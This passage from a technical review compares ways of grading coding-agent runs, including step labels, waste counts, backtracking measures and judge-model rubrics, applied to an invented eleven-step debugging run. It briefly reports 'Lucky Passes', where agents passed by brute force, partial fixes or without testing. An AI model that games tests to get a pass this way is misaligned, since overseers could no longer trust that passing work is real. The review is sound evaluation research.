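The 22% should not be read as waste either. In the invented run, an annotator who reads the rule strictly marks steps 4 and 7, or 18% of the 11 steps. An annotator who counts the test run and the revert as part of the failed attempt marks four steps, or 36%. The instructions leave this choice open, and it moves the run from below the average for solved runs to near the average for unsolved ones.

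Longer runs brought diminishing returns. With Claude Sonnet 4, agents solved 30.1% of tasks within 20 steps, 38.0% within 40 and 41.7% within 100, and a limit of 150 or more did not improve the rate further. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents that commit early to a wrong hypothesis and spend the extra steps on redundant exploration and trial-and-error edits.

They also tested whether models could find the bad steps. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged steps that the annotators marked, with recall, the share of marked steps that the model flagged. Three models given only the log and a prompt scored 16% to 19%. CodeTracer first converts the log into a standard format and arranges the steps in a tree. A step that only inspects the project stays under the current state, and a step that changes something opens a new branch. The model then uses the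 tree to pick out suspicious parts of the run and reads only those steps in full.

With this method the same models scored 46% to 48%, a large improvement, and used about half as many tokens. GPT-5 scored best, but only 45% of the steps it flagged were on the annotators' list (precision), and it found only 51% of the steps on that list (recall). Its score fell from 53% on easy runs to 40% on hard ones.

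It is less certain which part of CodeTracer accounts for the improvement. A simpler version without the tree scored about 19%, hardly better than prompting alone. However, the scores for prompting and the full system match the F1 calculated from average precision and recall, while the simpler version's scores do not. Calculated that way, its scores would be 22% to 23%.

The task is still hard for later models. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which uses a different measure, six of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, located the critical step in only 12.8% to 23.3% of SWE-bench Pro runs. Yeh and colleagues train a small model instead of prompting one. They train it on the internal representations of about 80 successful runs and flag steps in failed runs that depart from the learned pattern. On their own labels, this scored an F1 of 44%, against 18% for a prompted GPT-5, though two standard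 anomaly detectors reached 41%. Because the training runs have no step labels, the method treats any detours they contain as normal.

Some of the errors in the CodeTracer test may come from the instructions rather than the models. Under the prompt, a change is incorrect if it was wrong "given the evidence available at that time" and led the task in the wrong direction. The annotators, however, know the reference solution and trace failures back from the end of the run. In successful runs, their trial-and-error label depends entirely on what the agent did later. If the evidence at step 4 of the invented run favoured parser.py, a model that follows the prompt should leave the patch unmarked, while an annotator who follows the guidelines should mark it. The prompt is also inconsistent, because it includes an instruction to identify exploratory steps that the agent did not use later. Anyone who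 tests a judge on CodeTraceBench should first give it the same rule the annotators used.

In a final experiment, Li and colleagues gave agents a second attempt at tasks they had failed. Each agent received CodeTracer's diagnosis as a hint at the start and had the same limits on steps and tokens as before. The diagnosis took another 5,200 to 8,400 tokens on average, depending on the model. Pass rates rose for every model. Some of the rise may come from the extra attempt, because the fresh starts by Shen and colleagues showed that a second attempt can succeed without a hint, and Li and colleagues describe no control group that tried again without one. Li and colleagues also caution that the experiment doesn't establish the diagnoses as a general training signal.

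### Recovered and unrecovered errors

In their study of command-line agents, Zhao and colleagues distinguish an error, which is a faulty step, from a failure, which is the outcome of the whole run. They labelled 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked the evidence and made the final decisions. Kappa for the main labels in failed runs ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. Most of the runs come from data Li and colleagues released, so the two studies are not independent.

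In each failed run, the annotators marked the error that decided the outcome (median about step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (about step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (about step 16). In one run, a command to enter the project folder failed without a message at step 2. The agent built an entire website in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23. An annotator who looked only for error messages would have placed the mistake 21 steps too late.

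Errors were also common in successful runs, and in 71% of these runs the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. Before the point of no recovery, agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. Part of that difference follows from the definitions, since an agent can rarely recover from an error without responding to it.

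The invented run is typical by this standard. The wrong patch in step 4 is a recovered error, and the correct patch follows five steps later. Counting every error as a fault would lower the grades of most successful runs.

However, a grader can apply this distinction only after the run ends. Zhao and colleagues had a model read only the beginning of a run and decide whether it had already passed the point of no recovery. When the model flagged a run, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the cases when it was given just the name of the task, and 28.8% when it was also given the requirements. It typically gave no advance warning. "Unrecoverable" also means only that this agent did not recover, and another agent might have.

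### Choosing a rule

The rules for failed runs are suited to finding out why an agent fails. CodeTraceBench's backward tracing gives a single starting point for each chain of errors, which is convenient for fixing the agent. The rule from Yeh and colleagues is better when several mistakes contributed, and errors that the agent corrected don't count against it.

The CodeTraceBench labels are a good way to measure wasted effort in successful runs, provided that redundant and trial-and-error steps are reported separately, because redundant steps are mostly waste while trial-and-error steps include useful experiments. The CUAStepBench rule cannot measure wasted effort because it ignores harmless detours. It suits cases where only the final state matters, such as checking whether the agent left a user's documents intact.

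The three labels of AgentProcessBench are the best starting point for judging the agent's decisions, but a −1 for a mistake should not carry over to a test or other check that could reveal it. The instructions should also state that a failed test can be labelled +1 if it narrows down the cause.

Labels that work for analysis may not work as training rewards. Wan and colleagues assign a score to each of their nine classes, including −0.05 for a detour and +0.05 for correcting an error, so undoing a detour can cancel its penalty. When they added the average step score to the reward for the whole run, one model's success rate on unseen presentation-editing tasks rose from 33.6% to 38.8%. Across six combinations of model and application, their reward beat the benchmark's own fixed checks by an average of 3.3 points. But when they also gave each step its own score, results ranged from 10.0 points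 worse to 10.3 points better, with no consistent gain.

Anyone labelling new data can postpone part of the choice between rules by recording separately whether each step was reasonable on the evidence at the time, whether the agent learned anything new from it, whether the agent later undid it, and whether any harm remained at the end. Most of the labels in the table above follow from these answers, and later users can combine the answers differently without rereading the runs. Two people should label the same sample of successful and failed runs, because none of these studies reports how well annotators agree about detours in successful coding runs.

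## Counting retries, reverts and run length from the log

Human labelling is slow, and the written rules conflict on how to grade detours. A faster method is to have a program count repeated commands, undone edits and steps in the logs, which it can do across thousands of runs with the same result every time. The counts are hard to interpret, because a revert may repair damage or throw away a correct fix, and a long run may result from the agent's mistakes or from a hard bug.

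### How AgentLens scores a run

*AgentLens*, the study that found the "Lucky Passes", scores runs without using a language model as a judge. The runs come from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent.

The program first gives each step a stage label. Exploration (E) means searching and reading, implementation (I) means editing source files, verification (V) means running tests, and orchestration (O) means planning and bookkeeping. The label depends partly on what the agent did earlier, so opening a file counts as exploration before the agent has edited it and as verification afterwards. To check the scheme, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps. They agreed closely (kappa 0.93), and the program matched their consensus on 94% of the 192 steps where they reached one.

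The program then merges five passing runs of each task into a reference graph. Runs that begin with equivalent steps share a path, and the graph branches where their steps differ. Two steps are equivalent if, for example, they touch the same function or run similar search commands. The program never includes a run in the reference it is compared with. Of the 60 tasks, 47 had enough passing runs to build a reference.

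The quality score that sorts runs into tiers has a maximum of 100:

$$q = 0.25\,\text{Cov} + 25\,\Phi_{\text{coh}} + 18\,\text{SC} + 12\,\text{WS} + 0.10\,\Phi_{\text{struct}} + 0.10\,O$$

Cov is the percentage of the closest reference path that the run covers, and $\Phi_{\text{struct}}$ is a similar percentage that also accounts for order. SC is the fraction of the reference's stages that the run matches, and WS is the similarity between the two sequences of stages. $O$ is 100 for a passing run and 0 for a failing one. A pass therefore adds 10 points, and resemblance to the reference adds up to 65. Coherence, $\Phi_{\text{coh}}$, adds up to 25 and measures how steadily the run moves forward through the stages. A passing run is "Ideal" at 70 or above, "Solid" from 47 up to 70, and "Lucky" below 47.

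Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula for coherence is

$$\Phi_{\text{coh}} = \frac{P + C}{P + C + B}\left(1 - \frac{r}{T}\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of forward moves, such as E→I, and $C$ is the number of moves into orchestration, which count as confirmations. $B$ is the number of backtracks, such as V→E and I→E. $T$ is the number of moves of any kind, including those that stay in the same stage, and $r$ is the number of blind retries.

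### Coherence in the invented run

| Step | Action | Stage | Move from the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code | E | |
| 2 | Read parser.py | E | Same stage |
| 3 | Write and run the reproduction script | V | Forward |
| 4 | Patch parser.py | I | V→I, not classified |
| 5 | Run the tests and the script | V | Forward |
| 6 | Revert the patch | I | V→I, not classified |
| 7 | Rerun the script, unchanged | V | Forward |
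| 8 | Read serializer.py | E | Backtrack |
| 9 | Patch serializer.py | I | Forward |
| 10 | Run the tests and the script | V | Forward |
| 11 | Submit | O | Confirmation |

These labels assume that writing and running the script counts as one verification step, that E→V counts as a forward move, and that the revert counts as an edit. The published description doesn't classify V→I, the move from a test back to editing, so the next table covers all three possibilities. That table also assumes that the program does not flag the rerun in step 7 as a blind retry.

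| Version of the run | V→I ignored | V→I counts as forward | V→I counts as a backtrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Without the pointless rerun (step 7) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Without reading serializer.py (step 8) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The only certain backtrack in this run is step 8, where the agent reads the file that contains the bug after a test fails. This is the best decision in the run, but it lowers the coherence score. If the agent had patched serializer.py without reading it, coherence would have been a perfect 1.00 in two of the three versions. In the third, it would have been slightly lower than in the recorded run, because patching straight after a test would count as a backtrack.

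The pointless rerun raises the score in all three columns because the program counts running a script after an edit as a forward move. If the program flagged the rerun, $r$ would be 1 and $T$ would be 10, which would lower each score in the first row by 0.1, to 0.77, 0.80 and 0.60. The result for step 7 therefore depends on whether the detector flags a repeat when other steps come between the two runs.

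The same problem affects longer debugging sessions. When an agent repeats a sensible cycle of seeing a test fail, reading more code, editing and testing again, each cycle adds two forward moves and one backtrack, so coherence falls towards 0.67. An agent that edits and tests without reading anything keeps a coherence of 1.00 unless V→I counts against it or the program flags its edits as blind retries.

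The backtrack in step 8 takes 3 or 4 points off the invented run's total if V→I is ignored, and endless careful debugging would take off about 8. Deductions of this size could move a borderline run into a lower tier, but they would not ruin a good run's score. A training reward based on coherence alone would be more harmful, because it would discourage the agent from reading code after a failed test.

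### What the reference excuses

*AgentLens* partly answers this objection. Besides the score, it reports five types of waste: regression loops, blind retries, redundant steps, unnecessary exploration and cyclic patterns. It does not count a behaviour as waste if the same behaviour appears in the passing runs that make up the reference. For example, reading a file after a failed test is not counted if a successful agent did the same.

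This exemption does not cover backtracks in the coherence formula, which the program counts without comparing them to the reference. Step 8 would lower the invented run's coherence even if all five reference runs had made the same move. The waste report and the quality score are largely separate, since blind retries are the only waste type in the formula.

Five runs are also a small sample of the sensible ways to debug a problem. The wrong patch to parser.py is excused only if one of those five agents made an equivalent edit, although the evidence that made parser.py look suspicious would be just as good if none had. At the same time, the exemption can excuse bad habits. For 30 of the 47 tasks, the passing runs available for the reference include at least one Lucky Pass. When the researchers rebuilt the references without them, the share of Lucky Passes rose from 8.3% to 9.2%. (Both figures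 are below the published 10.7% because the references in this check were built differently.)

### What the waste counts show

Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 were Ideal, 785 Solid and 122 Lucky. Most of the Lucky runs were not long struggles. The agent reached a fix by brute force in only 42 of them, or 3.7% of all passing runs. In another 41, the tests accepted a partial fix, and in 19 very short runs the agent never tested its work. The agent found a valid but unusual solution in 15 and explored far too much in 5.

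One task, from the requests project, accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes. The researchers describe one of these runs in which the agent wrote only a reproduction script, and another in which it made no edit at all. A run that changes no source code should not be able to fix a failing test, so either the program missed an edit or the tests for this task can pass without a fix.

The table shows how many runs contained each type of waste.

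| Type of waste | Failing runs | Passing runs | Ideal runs | Lucky runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression loops | 39.5% | 38.7% | 47.6% | 18.0% |
| Blind retries | 44.9% | 46.0% | 44.5% | 39.3% |
| Redundant steps | 47.6% | 50.7% | 57.2% | 24.6% |
| Unnecessary exploration | 9.6% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| Cyclic patterns | 44.5% | 33.6% | 41.5% | 15.6% |

Blind retries and redundant steps are slightly more common in passing runs than in failing ones, and regression loops are about equally common in both. Only unnecessary exploration and cyclic patterns are clearly more common in failing runs. The researchers attribute the small differences to run length, because the best passing runs are longer and more thorough than most failing ones.

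Every type of waste is also rarer in Lucky runs than in Ideal ones. But Lucky runs that contain blind retries lose an average of 11.4 steps to them, compared with 2.7 for Ideal runs that contain them. Part of this difference comes from how runs are classified, because blind retries lower the score used to label runs as Lucky.

The order reverses for total waste. Multiplying the frequency of each type by the average number of steps it wastes gives about 13 wasted steps per Ideal run and 7 per Lucky run. The tiers mostly reflect how closely a run resembles other passing runs, not how much effort it wastes.

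Some of the waste is clear. In one Django task, GPT-4.1 had a working one-line fix by step 6 and ran the tests successfully at step 43. It then explored for another 57 steps, repeatedly listing the same directories, and the last five listings were identical. The run used 2.6 million tokens.

### Why failed runs are longer

The simplest count is the number of steps. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared passing and failing runs of three agents on two versions of SWE-bench. Failed runs were longer on average in all six combinations, by 12.6% to 82.5%. Their lengths also varied more, especially for the agent Prometheus. The researchers suggest that stopping unpromising runs early could save computation.

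However, these averages compare runs on different tasks, and hard tasks make runs both longer and more likely to fail. Suppose an agent always takes 20 steps on an easy task and 60 on a hard one. It attempts 100 of each and solves 90 of the easy tasks and 30 of the hard ones. Its passing runs average 30 steps and its failing runs 55, so failures are 83% longer. Yet passing and failing runs on each task are the same length, so a grader that penalized long runs would only be penalizing the agent for getting hard tasks.

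*Beyond Resolution Rates* tests for this with 19 agents that attempted the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%, and every agent took more steps on the tasks that fewer agents solved.

They then compared agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The pattern reversed, with agents that solved a task taking 44.0 steps on average and agents that failed taking 39.6. The solvers took more steps on 263 of the 416 tasks, or 63%.

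The reversal shows that length alone is a poor sign of failure, and the researchers advise against using it as one. It doesn't prove that extra steps help, because the solvers and non-solvers are different agents, and stronger agents may just be more thorough. A better test would run the same agent many times on the same task and compare its successful and failed runs, but each agent in this study attempted each task only once.

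How an agent spent its steps was more closely related to success. Agents that made their first edit later solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent more of the run on tests and other checks also tended to do better (0.50), though one solved 78% of tasks with almost no checking. These correlations compare 19 agents, not individual runs, and each agent kept much the same habits on simple and complex tasks. They are a reason to examine an agent that edits too early, but they do not show that the early patch in a particular run, such as step 4 of the invented run, was a mistake.

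A penalty for length could also encourage agents to skip testing. The 19 Lucky Passes in which the agent never tested its work averaged only 3.2 steps, so it would penalise them least.

### Backtracking and reverts

Instead of counting steps, a grader can check whether each edit brings the code closer to a correct fix. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, did this with patches that had passed the tests. They had 105 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, so most tasks had dozens of verified fixes to compare with. They reconstructed the code after each edit and calculated its distance from the nearest fix:

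$$D(t) = 1 - \max_{P}\frac{|d(t) \cap P|}{|P|}$$

Here $d(t)$ is the set of lines the agent has changed by time $t$, and $P$ is the set of changed lines in a verified fix. $D$ is 1 when the agent's changes include no lines from any verified fix and 0 when they include every line from at least one. An edit that raises $D$ is a backtrack. The backtracking rate is the number of backtracks divided by the number of edits that change $D$.

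The results show little connection between backtracking and success. In the successful runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14.2% of the edits that changed the distance were backtracks, compared with 9.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, yet both models solved 80.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 had a rate of only 1.3% and solved 80.2%. Across the 24 models in the researchers' table, the correlation between backtracking and solve rate is about +0.4, so if anything, the models that backtracked more solved slightly more tasks. The backtracking rates come only from successful runs, so they do not show whether a backtrack makes a run more likely to fail.

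The rate also depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell to 1.7%, and no model exceeded 6%. A grader using a fixed limit on backtracking would therefore judge the same model differently on each benchmark.

When an agent backtracks from a correct fix, it may be making a mistake or running an experiment, and only the later steps show which. Gupta and colleagues describe a run of each kind. In a Django task, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a correct fix early on, replaced it with a more complicated condition and never returned to it, and the run failed. In an astropy task, Gemini 3.1 Pro removed its correct fix to see how the original code behaved. This exposed a second bug, and the agent fixed both. The second bug was outside the task, so the benchmark gave no credit for fixing it.

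The number of backtracks counted can depend on which commands the agent uses. Agents sometimes set their changes aside with `git stash`, test the original code, and restore the changes with `git stash pop`. The researchers don't count these pairs as backtracks because the agent is only running a test. But they do count a backtrack if the agent runs the same test by reverting the file and then rewriting the fix.

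In the invented run, this measure finds no backtracking. If no verified fix shares lines with the wrong patch, $D$ stays at 1 through the wrong patch and its revert, then falls to 0 with the correct fix. The measure records when an agent loses a correct fix, but not when it tries and abandons a wrong one.

As a cross-check, Gupta and colleagues also divided the number of reverts by the number of edits. This ranked the models in nearly the same order as the distance measure, with 14.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the two measures can still give very different results for a single run, as they do for the invented run, which has one revert and two patches and therefore a revert rate of 50%.

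Neither count includes abandoned work that the agent leaves in place. $D$ reaches 0 once the code contains a complete fix, no matter how much else the agent has changed. Leftovers are common even in successful patches. About 31% of the changed lines in the collected patches came from files that were in neither the original project nor the official fix, such as reproduction scripts and build files. The researchers had to filter most of these out before comparing the patches.

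One argument against penalizing reverts is that an agent that has made a harmless but useless edit would get a better grade for leaving it in the patch than for removing it. A maintainer would then have to review code that does nothing.

### Labelling what happened to each action

TraceProbe, the program that Shu and colleagues built to compare coding agents, labels each action by its effect. An edit has "survived" if it remains at the end of the run and is "reverted" if a later edit to the same file overwrites it. Reading or searching a relevant file is "justified", and so is running a test. A successful read or search outside the files that the official fix changes is "off-anchor". Other successful actions, such as updating a plan, are "recorded", and unsuccessful actions are "failed".

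The labels describe what happened, not whether the action was right. In the invented run, the agent removed a wrong but harmless patch from parser.py, so the patch is labeled "reverted". If the agent had left it in, it would be labeled "survived", like the correct fix.

The researchers count the failed and reverted actions and divide by the total number of actions, excluding pure reasoning. They call the result the "harmful ratio". The table gives the median ratio for each of the five combinations of agent program and model that they tested on 500 tasks.

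| Agent program and model | Tasks solved | Median harmful ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 0.10 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 0.07 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 71.6% | 0.12 |
| OpenCode, Opus 4.6 | 71.4% | 0.08 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 0.20 |

GPT-5.4's ratio was twice as high in OpenCode as in Codex, so the ratio depends on the program around the model as well as on the model. A lower ratio does not always go with more solved tasks, since OpenCode with Opus 4.6 had a lower ratio than Codex but solved fewer.

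"Harmful" is also a misleading name if it includes failing tests. The definitions don't specify whether a failing test run is "failed" or "justified". If it is justified, the invented run has one harmful action in 11, the reverted patch, and a ratio of 0.09. If it is failed, steps 3, 5 and 7 also count, and the ratio rises to 0.36. The first ratio is among the better results in the table and the second is much worse than any of them, yet most of the increase comes from useful tests. Anyone using such a ratio should separate commands that could not run from tests that ran properly and reported a problem.

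TraceProbe also detects named patterns. The most reliable was the search loop, defined as at least ten searches or file reads in a row with no edit or test. It appeared in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones, and was also more common in failures on SWE-bench Pro. But it appeared in 67.6% of runs on hard tasks and 34.2% on easy ones, so task difficulty may explain much of the gap between failed and successful runs.

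Other patterns were less stable across benchmarks. Repeatedly reading and editing the same file while the edits fail or get reverted was more common in failed runs on SWE-bench Verified but more common in successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Repeated searches for the same text showed the same reversal. Ending a run without a recognized test was slightly more common in successful runs on Verified (63.2% against 58.2%) and more common in failed runs on Pro. A penalty tuned on one benchmark could therefore reward the wrong behaviour on another.

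Comparing a run with a successful one doesn't fully solve this. Shu and colleagues checked how often their verdict changed when they compared the run with a different successful one. The verdict on the choice of files changed in only 0.7% of cases, but the verdict on the stability of edits, which includes rewrites and repeated failures, changed in 22.1%. Successful agents tend to work in the same files but make and undo different edits.

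### Which counts can lower a grade

| Count | Invented run | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of a command on identical code with identical output | 1 | Small penalty |
| Abandoned edits or scratch files left in the patch | None, if the agent deletes its script | Penalty on the patch |
| Tokens, time and money | Not specified | Separate cost, compared on the same task |
| Steps | 11 | Description |
| Coherence | 0.60 to 0.89 | Description |
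| Edits that move away from a known fix | 0 | Description |
| Reverts per edit | 1 in 2 | Description |
| Failed or reverted actions | 1 or 4 in 11 | Description |

An exact repeat is the safest thing to penalize, because the grader can tell from the log that the agent had no new information to gain. Whenever the agent runs a command, the grader should record a fingerprint of the project files, leaving out caches and other temporary files. If the same command later runs when the files have the same fingerprint and produces the same output, it is a repeat. This rule catches step 7 of the invented run, where the agent reran the script after patching parser.py and reverting the patch. A rule that looks for repeats with no edit in between would miss it. The grader should exempt commands that depend on a network or on chance.

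It is fair to take off points for leftover scratch files and unnecessary edits because they are part of what the agent delivers. Scratch files are easy to find. To check a suspicious edit, the grader can remove it and rerun the tests. If they still pass, the edit may be unnecessary, but someone should confirm this before taking off points, because the tests may not cover what the edit does.

Runs do differ in the resources they use, but the number of steps is a crude measure of this. One step may read a short file and another may run an hour of tests. It is better to report tokens, time and money directly, and to compare them only between runs that solved the same task, so that a failed run does not rank above a successful one just for using fewer resources.

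The remaining counts are useful for comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks, or for choosing which runs a person should read. If reverts rise suddenly after an update, someone should check what the agent was undoing and why before lowering the grade.

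## Writing instructions for a model that judges coding runs

A program can count reverts and repeats, but it cannot determine whether the agent understood a traceback. A judge model can read the traceback along with the agent's reasoning, but its grade depends heavily on its instructions. These are usually a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a description of what earns a high or low score on each. Three published designs instruct the judge differently about failure. Orchard excuses errors that the agent handles well, while SWE-TRACE and SWE-PRM press the agent to take fewer steps.

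### Grading the response to a failure

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an open framework for training agents, uses a judge's score as a process reward. When every attempt at a task fails, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all the same score and the model learns nothing. The judge's score is meant to provide a useful signal in those cases.

After a run ends, the judge reads the bug report, the steps and the final patch. It scores seven dimensions from 0 to 1, and a fixed weighted average combines the scores into one number. The last column of the table shows how a judge might score the invented run if the reproduction script makes an exact check but covers only one of the two behaviours that the hidden tests examine.

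| Dimension | Weight | What earns a high score | Invented run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix quality | 0.15 | A small patch that fixes the root cause, in files the agent has read | 1.0 |
| Self-test relevance | 0.18 | The agent's own test shows the bug before the fix and checks for it afterwards | 1.0 |
| Coverage | 0.12 | The agent's tests include edge cases | 0.5 |
| Rigor | 0.15 | The tests make precise checks instead of printing "passed" | 1.0 |
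| Discriminativeness | 0.14 | A wrong or partial patch would fail the agent's tests | 0.5 |
| Regression guard | 0.12 | The agent runs the project's existing tests | 1.0 |
| Verification integrity | 0.14 | The tests really ran, and the agent acted on failures | 1.0 |

The weighted total is 0.87. Six of the seven dimensions, with 85% of the weight, concern how well the agent checked its own work.

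The prompt's core principle is to "penalize based on the model's RESPONSE to evidence". The agent loses points for ignoring an error, misreading test output or submitting anyway, but not just because the log contains an error message. Peng and colleagues argue that most error messages in these runs come from normal exploration, so a judge that penalized each one would give misleading scores.

The judge also sees the official patch and the names of the fail-to-pass tests, when available. It may use them only to assess relevance, coverage and discriminativeness. The prompt forbids marking the agent down for writing a different patch or for not running the hidden tests. This limits hindsight grading. For example, the agent should not lose marks for suspecting parser.py first just because the judge knows the bug was in serializer.py.

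The judge must cite evidence by step number before it gives any scores, but it reads a shortened log that keeps only the beginning and end of long outputs. If the line naming serializer.py fell in the middle of a long traceback, the judge could not check whether the agent had acted on it.

In the invented run, the failing script in step 3 raises the score for relevance. The test run in step 5 counts towards the regression guard, and the revert in step 6 shows that the agent acted on the failure. The wrong patch does not lower the score, because fix quality covers only the final patch. But the pointless rerun does not lower it either, because no dimension covers repetition or length.

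The rubric is also more lenient towards ignored failures than its core principle suggests. If the agent had submitted the wrong patch right after step 5, fix quality and verification integrity could both fall to 0, but the other five scores could stay the same, for a total of 0.58. The run would keep two thirds of its process score even though the agent submitted a patch that had just failed the agent's own tests. The score therefore needs to be combined with the actual test result.

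### What the Orchard results isolate

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, in several ways and tested each version three times on SWE-bench Verified. One of their methods, balanced sampling, generates extra attempts at a task to balance passes and failures.

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results, with balanced sampling | 69.1% |
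| Reinforcement learning on test results, with word-by-word feedback from a larger model and no balanced sampling | 69.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with the rubric | 69.7% |

The version trained with the rubric scored 8.3 points higher than the base model, and the version trained on test results alone scored 7.7 points higher. The difference of 0.6 points is three tasks out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

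Even the 0.6 points may not measure only the rubric's effect. The version trained on test results alone used balanced sampling. The published description doesn't specify whether the rubric version did too, or how much weight the judge's score had beside the test result. The ablation experiments, which remove or vary one part of the method at a time, cover the training data, the agent program, fine-tuning on parts of failed runs, and reinforcement learning in general. None of them changes the rubric, so the contribution of its core principle is unknown.

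The judge's average score rose to 0.76 during training, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the agent became better at checking its work. But the training rewarded the agent for raising this score. An independent measure, such as how often the agent's own tests reject patches known to be wrong, would be stronger evidence.

### Writing a separate rubric for each issue

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a new rubric for every bug. The criteria can name the files and functions that should be relevant and describe the expected kind of edit. They can also require the agent to avoid repeated ineffective validation and to stay within a reasonable number of steps. Each criterion has its own weight. For the invented bug, one criterion might be a change to serializer.py within 15 steps.

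A second model scores the completed run against the rubric. Han and colleagues train it on pairs of runs, teaching it to give the better one a higher score. In some pairs, one run passed the tests and the other failed. In others, both runs were plausible and a judge preferred one under the rubric. Although the paper's abstract mentions feedback on intermediate steps, the training reward uses a single score, $s$, for the whole run:

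$$R = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail}\\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass}\end{cases}$$

The constant $\gamma$ lies between 0.5 and 1, so every passing run earns more than every failing one. With $\gamma = 0.7$, for example, failing runs earn at most 0.3 and passing runs at least 0.7. The rubric therefore affects only how a run ranks against others with the same result.

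This protects correct runs less than it seems to. Suppose the invented run scores $s = 0.6$ because of its detour, and three other, more direct attempts at the same task score 0.9. All four pass, so with $\gamma = 0.7$ their rewards are 0.88 and 0.97. The training method then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the invented run an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. Training therefore discourages every action in the invented run, including the correct fix and the test run that located the bug. A higher $\gamma$ would not help, because it cancels out when all the runs pass. On easy tasks, all the runs pass in most groups, and what the model learns from those groups depends only on the rubric.

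Han and colleagues compared this reward with a reward based only on test results, starting from the same fine-tuned model each time.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Test results only | With the rubric | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% | 29,800 → 26,800 |
| 30 billion parameters | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% | 30,600 → 27,600 |

The last column compares the two rewards. The rubric raised the share of solved tasks by 2.7 and 2.4 points and reduced token use by about 10%. This is better evidence for a rubric than Orchard's, because the comparison was designed to change only the reward. But training on test results made the smaller model worse, which accounts for more than half of the rubric's gain on that model. The experiment also tests the rubric as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the criteria on repetition and step budgets helped.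 Most of the benefit may have come from naming the relevant files. Cui and colleagues use SWE-TRACE as a baseline for SWE-MILE, which rewards measured changes in the code instead.

### Correcting the agent during the run

SWE-PRM, the system in *When Agents go Astray*, gives the agent feedback while it is still working, which can save time that a score given after the run cannot. A judge model checks for a fixed list of common inefficiencies, including redundant exploration, loops, and failure to stop once the agent has a solution, and then sends the agent short written feedback. This requires no retraining.

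On SWE-bench Verified, feedback from closed-source judge models raised the share of solved tasks from 40.0% to 50.6%, with the largest gains on medium and hard tasks. The added cost was as low as $0.2. Feedback based on the list worked better than feedback without it, which suggests that the list itself helped, though part of the gain could come from having a second model give advice. List-based feedback also worked better than telling the agent exactly what to do next, and it shortened runs.

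SWE-TRACE can also guide the agent during a run. The agent proposes several actions, the scoring model rates them, and the agent carries out only the highest-rated one. With this guidance, the larger model's result rose from 63.5% to 71.2%, while the average time per issue rose from 22.4 to 36.5 minutes. Generating several complete runs and choosing among them took 63.8 minutes and reached 69.9%. The smaller model gained only 1.8 points from the guidance.

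This is a form of foresight grading, since the model scores a proposed action before anyone knows its result. It could reject the rerun in step 7 as pointless, but it could not penalize the test run in step 5 for failing. However, scoring this way takes extra computation at every step. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) addresses the problem by deciding at each step whether comparing alternatives is worth the computation.

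### The invented run under the three designs

The table shows the likely effect of each step. The SWE-TRACE column assumes a rubric that names serializer.py, and the SWE-PRM column is an inference from the three inefficiencies listed above.

| Step | Orchard | SWE-TRACE | SWE-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Script reproduces the bug | Raises the score | No penalty | No warning |
| 4. Wrong patch to parser.py | No effect once the agent reverts it | Lowers the score, because the file is wrong | No warning |
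| 5. Tests fail, traceback leads to serializer.py | Raises the score | Probably no penalty, as the first check after an edit | No warning |
| 6. Revert | Raises the score, as a response to the failure | Uses up part of the step budget | No warning |
| 7. Unchanged rerun | No effect | Lowers the score, as repeated ineffective validation | Possible warning about a loop |

Of the three, only SWE-TRACE is likely to penalize the wrong patch, and it does so in hindsight, because the rubric names a file that the agent had not yet found. SWE-TRACE is also the most likely to penalize the rerun. SWE-PRM might not flag a single repeat, and a warning after step 7 would come too late to prevent that repeat, though it could prevent a second or third.

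### Excusing errors or saving steps

Orchard's rubric doesn't penalize an agent for taking many steps if it checks its work well, but SWE-TRACE's can take points off even a careful agent for taking too long.

Cost is the most obvious argument for fewer steps. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tested four agents on bugs that require edits in several places, failed attempts cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones. Harder bugs could explain part of that difference, but *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found a similar gap on a single software task, where failed runs used a median of 181,806 input tokens and completed runs used 81,510. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive runs on the same problem generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

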